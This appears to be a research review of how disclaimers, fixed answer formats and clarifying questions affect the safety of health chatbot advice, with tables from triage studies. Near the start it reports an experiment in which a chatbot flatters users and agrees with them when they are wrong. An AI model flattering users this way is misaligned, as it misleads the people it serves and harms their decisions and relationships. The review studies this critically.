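| Label | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | within ±0.08 | within ±0.08 | within ±0.08 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
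| The same, plus a warning that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two longer labels significantly lowered ratings of the chatbot, but none of the labels significantly affected the last two outcomes, which measure the chatbot's influence on the user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The longest label reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. So the longer labels may have had a small benefit.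 There is firmer evidence that the longest label did not meaningfully increase willingness to make amends, because the results rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more.

Flattery may also be unusually hard to warn against. None of the labels changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and the chatbot's influence may have come from those feelings. People may find it easier to doubt a claim about the outside world, such as a wrong recommendation about a headache, than to doubt praise.

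Some general warnings have worked. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a plain disclaimer reduced over-reliance on AI for the law-school questions. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment on made-up content from LLMs, a warning raised the share of major fabrications that people detected from 48.4% to 57.4%, and of minor ones from 25.3% to 31.8%. It did not make them more suspicious of genuine content. Even with the warning, people missed more than four in ten major fabrications and about two-thirds of minor ones.

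One likely reason for the better result is that participants were asked to judge whether the text was true, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is trying to get rid of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used AI to get something done, and concludes that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures examined. It describes a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

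The content of the advice may matter more than any disclaimer attached to it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 short medical chats. Participants trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, although between 11% and 36% of them still judged each inaccurate reply to be accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The chats also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect.

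### Specific warnings and short lessons

A warning can also include an instruction. Bickmore and colleagues had 32 people read medication questions aloud to simulated voice assistants, which answered with advice that could cause serious harm. Some answers included a warning not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. People who heard this warning were significantly more likely to say they would contact a doctor or another health professional first.

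Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the instruction specifies what to check and who can check it. But the researchers asked participants what they would do next, and the instruction nearly gives them the answer. Repeating it in a laboratory is much easier than following it when you have a headache and must wait two days for an appointment.

Zhou and colleagues tried giving people more information about the risks. In their experiment with 500 American adults, one group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated health chat. The other four groups first read cards describing specific risks, each with an example of a bad reply and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some groups got cards specifically about health, and some got cards that also explained how LLMs produce such errors.

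On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 with the one-line disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards, while explaining the causes of errors made no significant difference. The effect varied with the task. For medical questions, people became less comfortable with an LLM relative to a search engine, but for emotional companionship they still preferred the LLM.

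On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to use an LLM for health. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, and the difference could be due to chance. But the cards raised confidence among people who knew more about LLMs and lowered it among those who disliked analytical thinking. Lower confidence may be good for some users, because the people in the one-line group who knew least about LLMs also trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them.

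Participants rated their trust just after reading a list of failures, so it may have fallen partly because those failures were fresh in their minds. The experiment also did not measure whether they made better decisions afterwards.

Lessons can be more selective than warnings. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested a short animation and a set of images, designed with members of the public, about which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT. The study analysed answers from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

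| | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier questions (whether to see a doctor, what a test result means, advice on a specific treatment) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Less risky questions (learning about a condition or its treatments, what a blood test measures, simplifying reliable information) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

People became more wary of asking the riskier questions and stayed just as willing to ask the others. A general warning would probably make people less willing to ask either kind. This result is closer to appropriate reliance than a general fall in trust. But the lessons had just told participants which questions were riskier, so the result shows that they understood and accepted the message. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that intentions often don't carry over into behaviour. The researchers also made sure that participants watched material that many people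 would scroll past at home.

Whether the advice in such a lesson is good also depends on how accurate the models are and what people would use instead. Avoiding the chatbot helps someone who then rings a nurse or reads a reliable website, but may harm someone who would otherwise get no advice. The key messages date from late 2023 and early 2024. If models become better at triage than the alternatives, a lesson that keeps people from asking them whether to see a doctor will do harm until someone updates it.

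Telling people where a particular system tends to fail avoids some of this problem. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people to catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A triage chatbot could carry a warning that it often underestimates the urgency of diabetic emergencies, for example, if its developer had measured this. Users would still need to recognise that the warning applied to them. A later section covers a different safeguard, warnings that appear only when the chatbot has low confidence in a particular answer.

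### The case for keeping disclaimers

Informed consent is a reason to tell people about a system's limits even if knowing them doesn't change what people do. Someone deciding whether to follow medical advice is entitled to know that no doctor has checked it, just as a patient is entitled to hear the risks of an operation they will have anyway. Reis and colleagues regard a disclaimer or referral as the minimum standard for medical replies. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory and to vary with the seriousness of the question. This variation might also slow habituation.

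Disclaimers also cost very little to add, so even a tiny benefit could justify them, and the existing trials could easily have missed one. If a disclaimer reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 48%, 20,000 fewer people would accept it for every million who received it. A trial in which each person made one decision would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, whereas the flattery experiment had roughly 650.

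Trials could also miss a harm large enough to cancel this benefit. If a model is right 90% of the time, the benefit would disappear if acceptance of right advice fell by just over 0.2 percentage points, according to the break-even formula. Detecting a fall that small from 95% would take more than 150,000 people per group. An effect too small for trials to detect could therefore be good or bad for users overall.

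Companies also use disclaimers to limit their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues judge that this protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The case suggests that a company cannot easily make its customers responsible for finding errors, although the decision did not depend on a disclaimer. Companies may also advertise their chatbots as reliable, which undermines any warning they display.

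The main danger is that a developer or regulator assumes a disclaimer has solved the problem. If a model regularly tells people with a medical emergency to wait, adding a disclaimer is far cheaper than fixing the model, but the evidence gives no reason to expect it to protect people nearly as well.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and seldom require a warning that the advice may be wrong. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York has required operators of AI companions to give all users a similar notice since November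 2025, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty was scheduled to apply from August 2026.

The flattery experiment tested almost exactly this kind of notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human", and found no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This is evidence against relying on such notices to protect people from bad advice. It is weaker evidence on whether they prevent deception, because most participants had probably already realised that they were talking to a machine. The same notice would tell someone who believes a human nurse is typing the replies something important.

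California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover general chatbots that people consult at home.

The evidence supports the contact instructions more than the notice that AI wrote the message. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond, and the voice-assistant experiment suggests the same. The exemption may help even more, because it gives clinics a reason to have a professional correct the message before the patient reads it. Its weakness is that busy clinicians may not review the messages carefully,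 and the law sets no test for how carefully they do so.

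## Does limiting the answer to fixed options make advice safer?

A fixed list of answers makes advice shorter and clearer, but no trial has yet shown that the list itself leads laypeople to safer decisions. In a Berlin trial, people made better decisions after seeing results from a symptom app with fixed levels of care, but the app also gave different advice from the chatbot it was compared with, so the fixed levels may not explain the improvement. In tests without users, making a model pick from a list has lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. Part of the difference comes from how researchers score free-text answers.

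### A list for the system and a list for the user

A fixed list of options can restrict either the system's recommendation or the user's choice. Symptom apps usually restrict the recommendation. They ask a series of questions and then recommend a level of care, such as seeing a doctor within a few days. Experiments usually restrict the user's choice, because researchers can easily mark a ticked box right or wrong.

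Restricting the system can prevent vague or contradictory advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives an example from May 2026, when a user told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT advised them to sit down and sip water, and to call 911 if they had any of about a dozen warning signs. It then listed harmless causes and ended with four questions. Each part is reasonable, but a dizzy person would have to work out which part to act on. A system that could recommend only one action at a time would have to make that choice for them.

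The same restriction can remove the most useful part of a reply. The dizzy user had given too little information for any recommendation, so the right action was to ask for more. A list that runs from staying at home to calling an ambulance doesn't let the AI ask a question or give conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a blood sugar reading is above a certain level.

Developers could add "I need to know more" to the list, but models may rarely choose it. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 patient messages and sorted their free-text replies into four actions, including asking for information. When that was the right action, only 19.0% of replies did so. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the share to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early. These shares may be slightly too low, because the researchers limited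 the length of replies and models often put their questions last.

Having to choose from a fixed list forces users to turn a long reply into a decision. The list may also include a service they hadn't considered, such as an urgent appointment with a family doctor. But it doesn't correct the advice. Someone with a sudden headache who has just read that it is probably a migraine can tick "self-care" and carry on. The list also leaves out sensible plans that combine several steps, such as ringing a nurse and going to hospital if nobody answers.

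There is little evidence on whether limiting users to fixed options helps. In the Oxford trial, everyone chose from the same five dispositions, with or without a chatbot, so the trial could not show what effect the list had.

### The Berlin trial

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how ChatGPT and the symptom app Ada affected the decisions of 600 laypeople in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 cases taken from descriptions that real patients wrote while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw the result from one of the systems and chose again.

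Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results varied with the kind of care the case needed.

| Right choice | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
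| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Most of Ada's benefit came from telling people they could stay at home. Judging by the percentages, the Ada group gave 34 more correct answers after seeing the advice, 29 of them in self-care cases. The ChatGPT group got five more emergencies and three more appointment cases right, but ten more self-care cases wrong.

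ChatGPT's advice may therefore have had an effect even though accuracy didn't change. If a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless visit, catching five more emergencies prevents more harm than avoiding ten needless visits. But only 22 people in each group had an emergency case, and chance could explain the improvement with either system.

The trial cannot show whether Ada's fixed levels of care led to the better decisions. Participants saw result screens that the researchers had prepared and did not use Ada or ChatGPT themselves. The screens differed in their advice, wording, layout and presentation of possible conditions. Ada had recommended the right level of care in 19 of the 27 cases, so participants who saw its screens often had good advice to follow.

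ChatGPT's caution may explain much of its result in the Berlin trial. HealthCapital, reporting on later research from the same Berlin university, notes that a system that mostly tells people to seek medical advice has little effect on their decisions. Most people in the trial had already chosen a doctor or emergency care before they saw any advice. After reading ChatGPT's reply, 39 people switched to more urgent care and 11 to less urgent care. With Ada, 32 switched to more urgent care and 48 to less. A chatbot that correctly told more people to stay at home might have done as well as Ada, even if it answered in ordinary prose.

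Interviews with 24 other people, who used the systems themselves, suggest that a shorter answer could help by overwhelming users less. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly. One said ChatGPT had listed the worst diagnoses first, which made them doubt their earlier view that the problem wasn't urgent. But participants also liked Ada's estimates of how common each condition was, and some trusted it because they believed it was an approved medical device. Any of these features could have affected decisions in the trial.

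### Why a list does not guarantee good advice

Symptom apps have for years chosen their advice from a fixed set of care levels, and their accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that apps chose the right level of care between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. The range was 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople on their own.

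Some of this variation arises because studies use different cases and different numbers of options. Guessing is right a third of the time with three options but only a fifth of the time with five. Still, an app at the bottom of that range would probably do more harm than good, however clearly it presented its advice.

A model can answer in the required format and still give dangerous advice, as a Japanese audit shows. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of symptoms and a list of ten actions, from waiting and resting to calling an ambulance. The audit produced 3,342 usable replies. In urgent cases, between 99.7% and 100% of the main recommendations, depending on the settings, were less urgent than the minimum acceptable level. For a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, the model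 usually chose self-care.

Using software to enforce the required format did not solve the problem. Reducing randomness made the replies more consistent, but the model then gave the same unsafe answer more often. The form also had separate fields for when to act and what to do if symptoms got worse. In many urgent cases, the model listed self-care as the main action but gave the timing as immediate.

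The failure rate is weak evidence of how often a real triage product would make this mistake. Harada told the model to behave as a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, so it may have predicted what an ordinary person would do rather than what they should do. Harada based the acceptable answers on Japanese research on emergency care and triage, and clinicians did not set them for the individual cases. The audit also had no free-text condition, so it doesn't show whether the list made the model's advice worse.

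### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports the best-known test of forced choice in triage. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 vignettes and presented each to ChatGPT Health in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care. They collected 960 replies in January 2026.

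Each message told the system to use only the information provided and to choose one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the problem
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The system also had to give a short explanation and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question.

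For half the vignettes, three doctors agreed on a single correct letter. ChatGPT Health chose it in 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases, but in only 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of cases suitable for home care. Most people would describe a minor complaint without test results or examination findings. When home-care vignettes left these out, only 4.7% of replies recommended staying at home.

The emergency result attracted the most attention. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) opened with it and also reported inconsistent crisis alerts for users with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

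The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only four vignettes, which covered asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 replies, and 28 of those mistakes were in asthma cases. The other 5 were among the 32 replies about ketoacidosis, and all 5 occurred when the message included test results.

The researchers later tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. Including these with the original emergencies would give an under-triage rate of 17%, but that figure would also depend on which emergencies the researchers had chosen. The study's headline figure leaves out another 24 vignettes of borderline emergencies, for which the doctors accepted either C or D. In these, 99.5% of replies were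 acceptable.

In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer objected to making the system answer with a letter and suggested letting it answer freely. The researchers replied that fixed answers made the scoring reproducible and left less to interpretation. They accepted that the format might change how much the system hedged, and said they had not tested other wordings. The reviewer also pointed out that 16 variants add little information about triage if they barely change the replies.

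Requiring ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter does not explain everything that went wrong. Its written explanations included signs that the asthma was getting worse, but played them down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. If those signs do call for emergency care, the explanations contain the same mistake as the letter.

### Two replications with opposite results

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports two studies of how the answer format affects triage results. In the first, the researchers wrote their own cases. They asked five models about one asthma emergency, 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text, and kept the medical content the same.

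When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, the correct answer, while GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times (16%) and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times (24%). In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In this case, forcing a letter made the advice of three of the five models look far more dangerous than it was in free text.

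The second study used the basic versions of the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, without the changes to race, access to care and so on. The researchers rewrote them to read like messages from patients, and a doctor checked that the facts and urgency stayed the same. Six models answered in four formats. Two of the models also assigned letters to the free-text replies.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy on all vignettes | Under-triage in the four emergencies |
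|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, test instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With patient-style messages, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when the model had to answer with a letter than when it answered in free text, and the measured under-triage of emergencies fell by more than half.

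The results probably differ for several reasons. The first study used new cases, many of them with few details, while the second kept the facts of the original vignettes. In the first study's overall comparison, the researchers removed both the general instructions to the model and the requirement to answer with a letter, so they could not separate the two effects. The second study changed the wording and the answer format separately.

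The free-text replies also differed in how easy they were to score. In the first study's asthma case, the judges could read them as clear recommendations for emergency care. In the second study, many replies to the emergencies recommended being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if certain conditions were met. Every free-text reply that a judge counted as under-triage in these four vignettes gave this kind of advice.

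### How scoring prose creates errors

One of the vignettes describes someone with type 1 diabetes who has symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results. The correct option is D, go to the emergency department now. In free text, the models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the person should check their blood sugar and ketones immediately. They also advised the person to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they could not check.

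| What the person finds | What the reply tells them to do |
|---|---|
| The readings are high | Go to the emergency department |
| They have no way to check | Go to the emergency department |
| The readings are not high | See a doctor today |

A judge had to reduce this reply to one letter. The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, which left "see a doctor today". That falls between C (within 24–48 hours) and D (the emergency department now), so a judge could choose C and record an under-triaged emergency. A reply telling the person to wait two days would have received the same score, although it is much more dangerous. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

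The judges disagreed with each other. Of the 12 free-text replies to the patient-style message, one judge marked 3 as D and the other marked 6. Of the 6 replies to the original wording, one judge marked 1 as D and the other marked 5, so the measured under-triage rate was either 83% or 17%, depending on the judge.

A different scale would also have changed the result. Hua and colleagues put same-day and emergency care in one category, so on their scale, advice to be seen that day would have counted as correct. Neither scale is right for every purpose. A delay of a few hours may matter little in some cases and a great deal in others, and a broad category hides that difference.

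Scoring may not explain the whole gap, because the models wrote a new reply in each format and may have given different advice. Conditional advice also has a weakness for laypeople, because it protects the person with diabetes only if they read to the end, do the check and act on the result. Someone who remembers only that they should see a doctor today may wait until the evening. These studies included no laypeople, so they did not measure how often this would happen.

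Some of the remaining disagreement is about what care the patient needs. In the asthma vignette without test results, the models mostly chose C even when they had to answer with a single letter. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free-text replies did not think this patient necessarily needed emergency care. A lower score on this vignette may therefore reflect a disputed answer key as much as a dangerous model.

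### Does the effect hold for other models?

Fixed options can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave patient-style versions of the same vignettes to three small models. Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points less accurate when it had to choose a letter than when it answered in free text. Gemma 3 12B was 10.0 points more accurate when it had to choose a letter, and Qwen3-8B was 6.7 points more accurate, although the Qwen result could be due to chance.

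The researchers then looked for the point at which the format made a difference. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity while they processed the case could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. When the models chose a letter, this information was weaker, and the medical signals that the researchers had identified were inactive. The list of options therefore seems to affect how a model turns what it has read into an answer. This evidence is correlational and comes from small models, and other internal signals may have differed earlier. But it gives developers a reason to test the final choice separately, even if a model describes the case well.

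In psychiatric cases, the format seems to matter less. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared a choice of four urgency levels with a one-sentence recommendation. Average accuracy was 53.2% with the fixed levels and 58.9% with the sentence. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies with the fixed levels and 96.2% with the sentence.

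The sentence had to say how soon the person should be seen, which left little room for the long conditional replies that are hard to score. The conditions also differed in more than format, because only the fixed-level instructions defined each level and described the task as psychiatric triage. In both conditions, most errors were towards more urgent care, including 763 of the 786 errors with fixed levels.

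### Fixed options as a test and as a product

Forced choice makes models easy to compare, because anyone can repeat the test and score it without interpreting prose. But the score depends on the list of options and the instructions as well as the model. Researchers who want to know how a chatbot advises the public also need to test free-text replies, have clinicians check the scoring, and let the chatbot ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* suggests writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model gets the same information if it asks for it.

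A product doesn't have to be as restrictive as a test, so it could put one recommended level of care at the top, with the reasons and the signs that would change the advice underneath, and let the system ask a question before recommending anything. This would make the confusing reply about dizziness clearer while keeping its useful parts. The list of care levels would need a same-day option wherever local services can offer one.

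*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested a similar design in an extra experiment. The researchers told models to reason like an experienced clinician, to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needed attention, and to give one of four levels of care with a reason. On the patient-style vignettes, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 86.7% when it gave only a letter to 90.0% with the new instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each model answered only once per vignette with the new instructions, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's 15-point fall suggests that a format should be tested on each model before it is used.

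Fixed levels also make it easier to correct a system that is consistently too cautious or not cautious enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency in similar ways but drew the lines between levels in different places. They worked out a correction for each chatbot from one set of messages and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised as many emergencies as before. Nobody yet knows whether the correction would work on new cases, where a mistaken adjustment could send home people who need emergency care.

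Some systems, such as the one in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), restrict the model further by making it follow set clinical flowcharts. This changes how the system reaches its recommendation as well as how it presents it.

The effect of the fixed list alone still needs to be tested in a trial that shows one group of laypeople a model's advice as ordinary prose and another group the same advice under a single recommended level of care. Both groups would choose what to do before and after seeing the advice, and some of the advice would be wrong. A clear instruction to stay at home may be easier to follow than a hedged one, which helps if the advice is right but does harm if the person has a bleed around the brain. The trial would need enough emergency cases to measure that harm, which the Berlin trial, with 22 in each group, did not have.

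## Does it help if the system asks the questions and follows a set protocol?

Chatbots that interview people before answering produce more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than chatbots that leave users to volunteer the details. Making a model follow a telephone-triage guideline has also greatly improved its accuracy on written notes. No published trial appears to show that either change leads laypeople to better decisions. In an experiment on everyday tasks, people who had answered questions checked the advice less and accepted more wrong answers.

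### Why the system should ask

Someone with a sudden headache may not know that the speed of onset matters, but a triage nurse would ask about it. If a system asks the questions, users who send incomplete messages, as some did in the Oxford trial, don't need to know what is missing.

Developers can let the model choose its questions as the conversation develops, or make it work through questions that experts wrote in advance, as guided legal interviews do. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with an ordinary chatbot. From June 2025 to April 2026, users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot, which Google assigned at random.

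- One version behaved much like ordinary Gemini and left users to decide what to mention.
- Two versions asked a doctor's standard questions, such as where the problem was, when it began and what made it worse. One kept to a fixed list, and the other could skip irrelevant questions.
- Two versions chose their own questions. One updated its list of possible diagnoses after every reply, and the other gave the list only at the end.

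Participants who had seen a healthcare provider reported the diagnosis they received. The chatbot's answer counted as correct if that diagnosis was among the first five on its list. All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77.5% with a fixed set of standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, but chance could explain that difference.

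The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper gives an average gain of 27.57% without making clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The ordinary version was right about 47% of the time in the first case and about 59% in the second.

Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 finished a conversation and 1,228 reported a usable diagnosis. The accuracy figures therefore leave out people who never saw a provider, including anyone who felt reassured and stayed at home. They also measure the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not of the user's decision. A list with both migraine and a bleed around the brain counts as correct for someone with a bleed, even if that person assumes it is a migraine and goes to bed.

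Real patients will complete an AI interview when a clinic offers one. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system questioned 100 patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston. Before suggesting any diagnosis, AMIE summarised the patient's account and invited corrections, which is a simple way to catch misunderstandings. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the doctors who watched every chat never had to stop one.

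But the study had no comparison group, and its patients had protections that a person alone at home does not: clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, the supervising doctor corrected any errors with the patient straight after the chat, and every patient then saw a clinician, as in the hospital trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*.

### Getting people to answer

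Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, developed Google's "Wayfinding AI" through four studies with a total of 163 people. In the final design, a conversation runs as follows:

1. The person types a health question.
2. The system shows its best answer so far in the right-hand column and asks clarifying questions in the left-hand column, under the person's message.
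3. The person replies, and the system updates the answer and asks what it still needs to know.

The researchers adopted the two columns after an earlier version failed. In the first study, ten people tried a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving an answer. All ten answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. In the second study, the system gave long answers and did not always put its questions in the same place. Only one in ten participants answered them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Users may therefore not provide the right detail even when the system asks for it.

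In the fourth study, the randomised comparison, 130 American adults each took a health question of their own to both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, and spent at least three minutes with each. The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a clarifying question in 87.7% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. When people asked about the cause of a symptom, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini.

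Participants rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. In a direct comparison of the two systems, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose next time.

These ratings don't show that anyone made a better decision. The researchers told participants not to act on the information and did not score the accuracy of the answers. The two systems differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the columns may account for some of the improvement.

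Showing an answer from the start is also risky. Someone with a sudden headache could see a painkiller suggested in the right-hand column and leave before answering a question about how the pain began. A system that holds back its answer avoids this but requires more patience from the user.

### Answering questions can make people less careful

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do with advice after answering questions. In the experiment, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. Half received a plan straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then received a plan that followed them.

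Every participant received one correct plan and two that each broke a stated requirement. They could accept a plan or ask for changes.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

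In one task, participants needed a smart lock fitted within a week. The assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. The flawed plan respected their answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of flawed plans when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel the matter is settled. Seeing their own preference in the plan may have the same effect, and the experiment could not separate these two explanations.

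People who answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant but did not report trusting it more. The high ratings for the Wayfinding AI could therefore coincide with more over-reliance.

In this experiment, the questions raised acceptance of flawed plans from 39% to 52%. Whether this does harm depends on how much the questions improve the advice. Because 39% is three quarters of 52%, they would have to cut the model's error rate by more than a quarter before people accepted fewer wrong answers overall. For example, if the questions reduced errors from 40% to 30% of cases, people would accept a wrong answer in 15.6% of cases with or without them. People would still accept more right answers, so the questions could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one were equally harmful.

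In the Fitbit study, interviewing cut the share of missed diagnoses by more than a quarter on either reading of the reported gain. This is encouraging but only a rough guide, because people may react differently to medical advice than to a shopping plan. Participants in the shopping task had little at stake, which may have made them careless. They could also check the plan against requirements that stayed on screen, whereas a patient has no such list and may find a medical mistake much harder to spot.

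### The missing trial

A trial could settle this by randomly assigning laypeople to a model that interviews them, the same model without the interview, or their usual sources, and scoring the course of action they choose. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, to show whether the interview makes people more likely to accept bad advice. The researchers would also have to follow up participants who gave up halfway, because leaving them out could make a long interview look better than it is.

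No such trial appears to have been published by early December 2026. The trial under way in Lahore comes close, but it will not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the answer's layout.

### Knowing when to ask

A system that always asks more questions would delay help for someone who already needs an ambulance. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether systems can judge when to ask for more information and when to advise the person what to do. They reconstructed its 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' questions. The information in each case is given in up to three stages. At each stage, the right action is to ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the person to urgent care.

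In one case, the patient first describes severe abdominal pain from a couple of weeks earlier, with frequent urination and pressure when using the bathroom. They still have back pain and sharp stomach pains, and ask why. In the second message, they add that a clinic found blood in their urine but ruled out pregnancy and infection, and that they are very weak and feel they might faint whenever they stand up. The right action is now to seek urgent care the same day. A model that had recommended a routine appointment after the first message would have to change its advice.

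The 11 models did much better once they had all the information. With the short instruction that had made them better at asking for missing information, they chose the right action at the final stage of a case 73.9% of the time, but they got every stage right only 34.9% of the time. In real use, an early mistake may end the conversation before the patient mentions the fainting.

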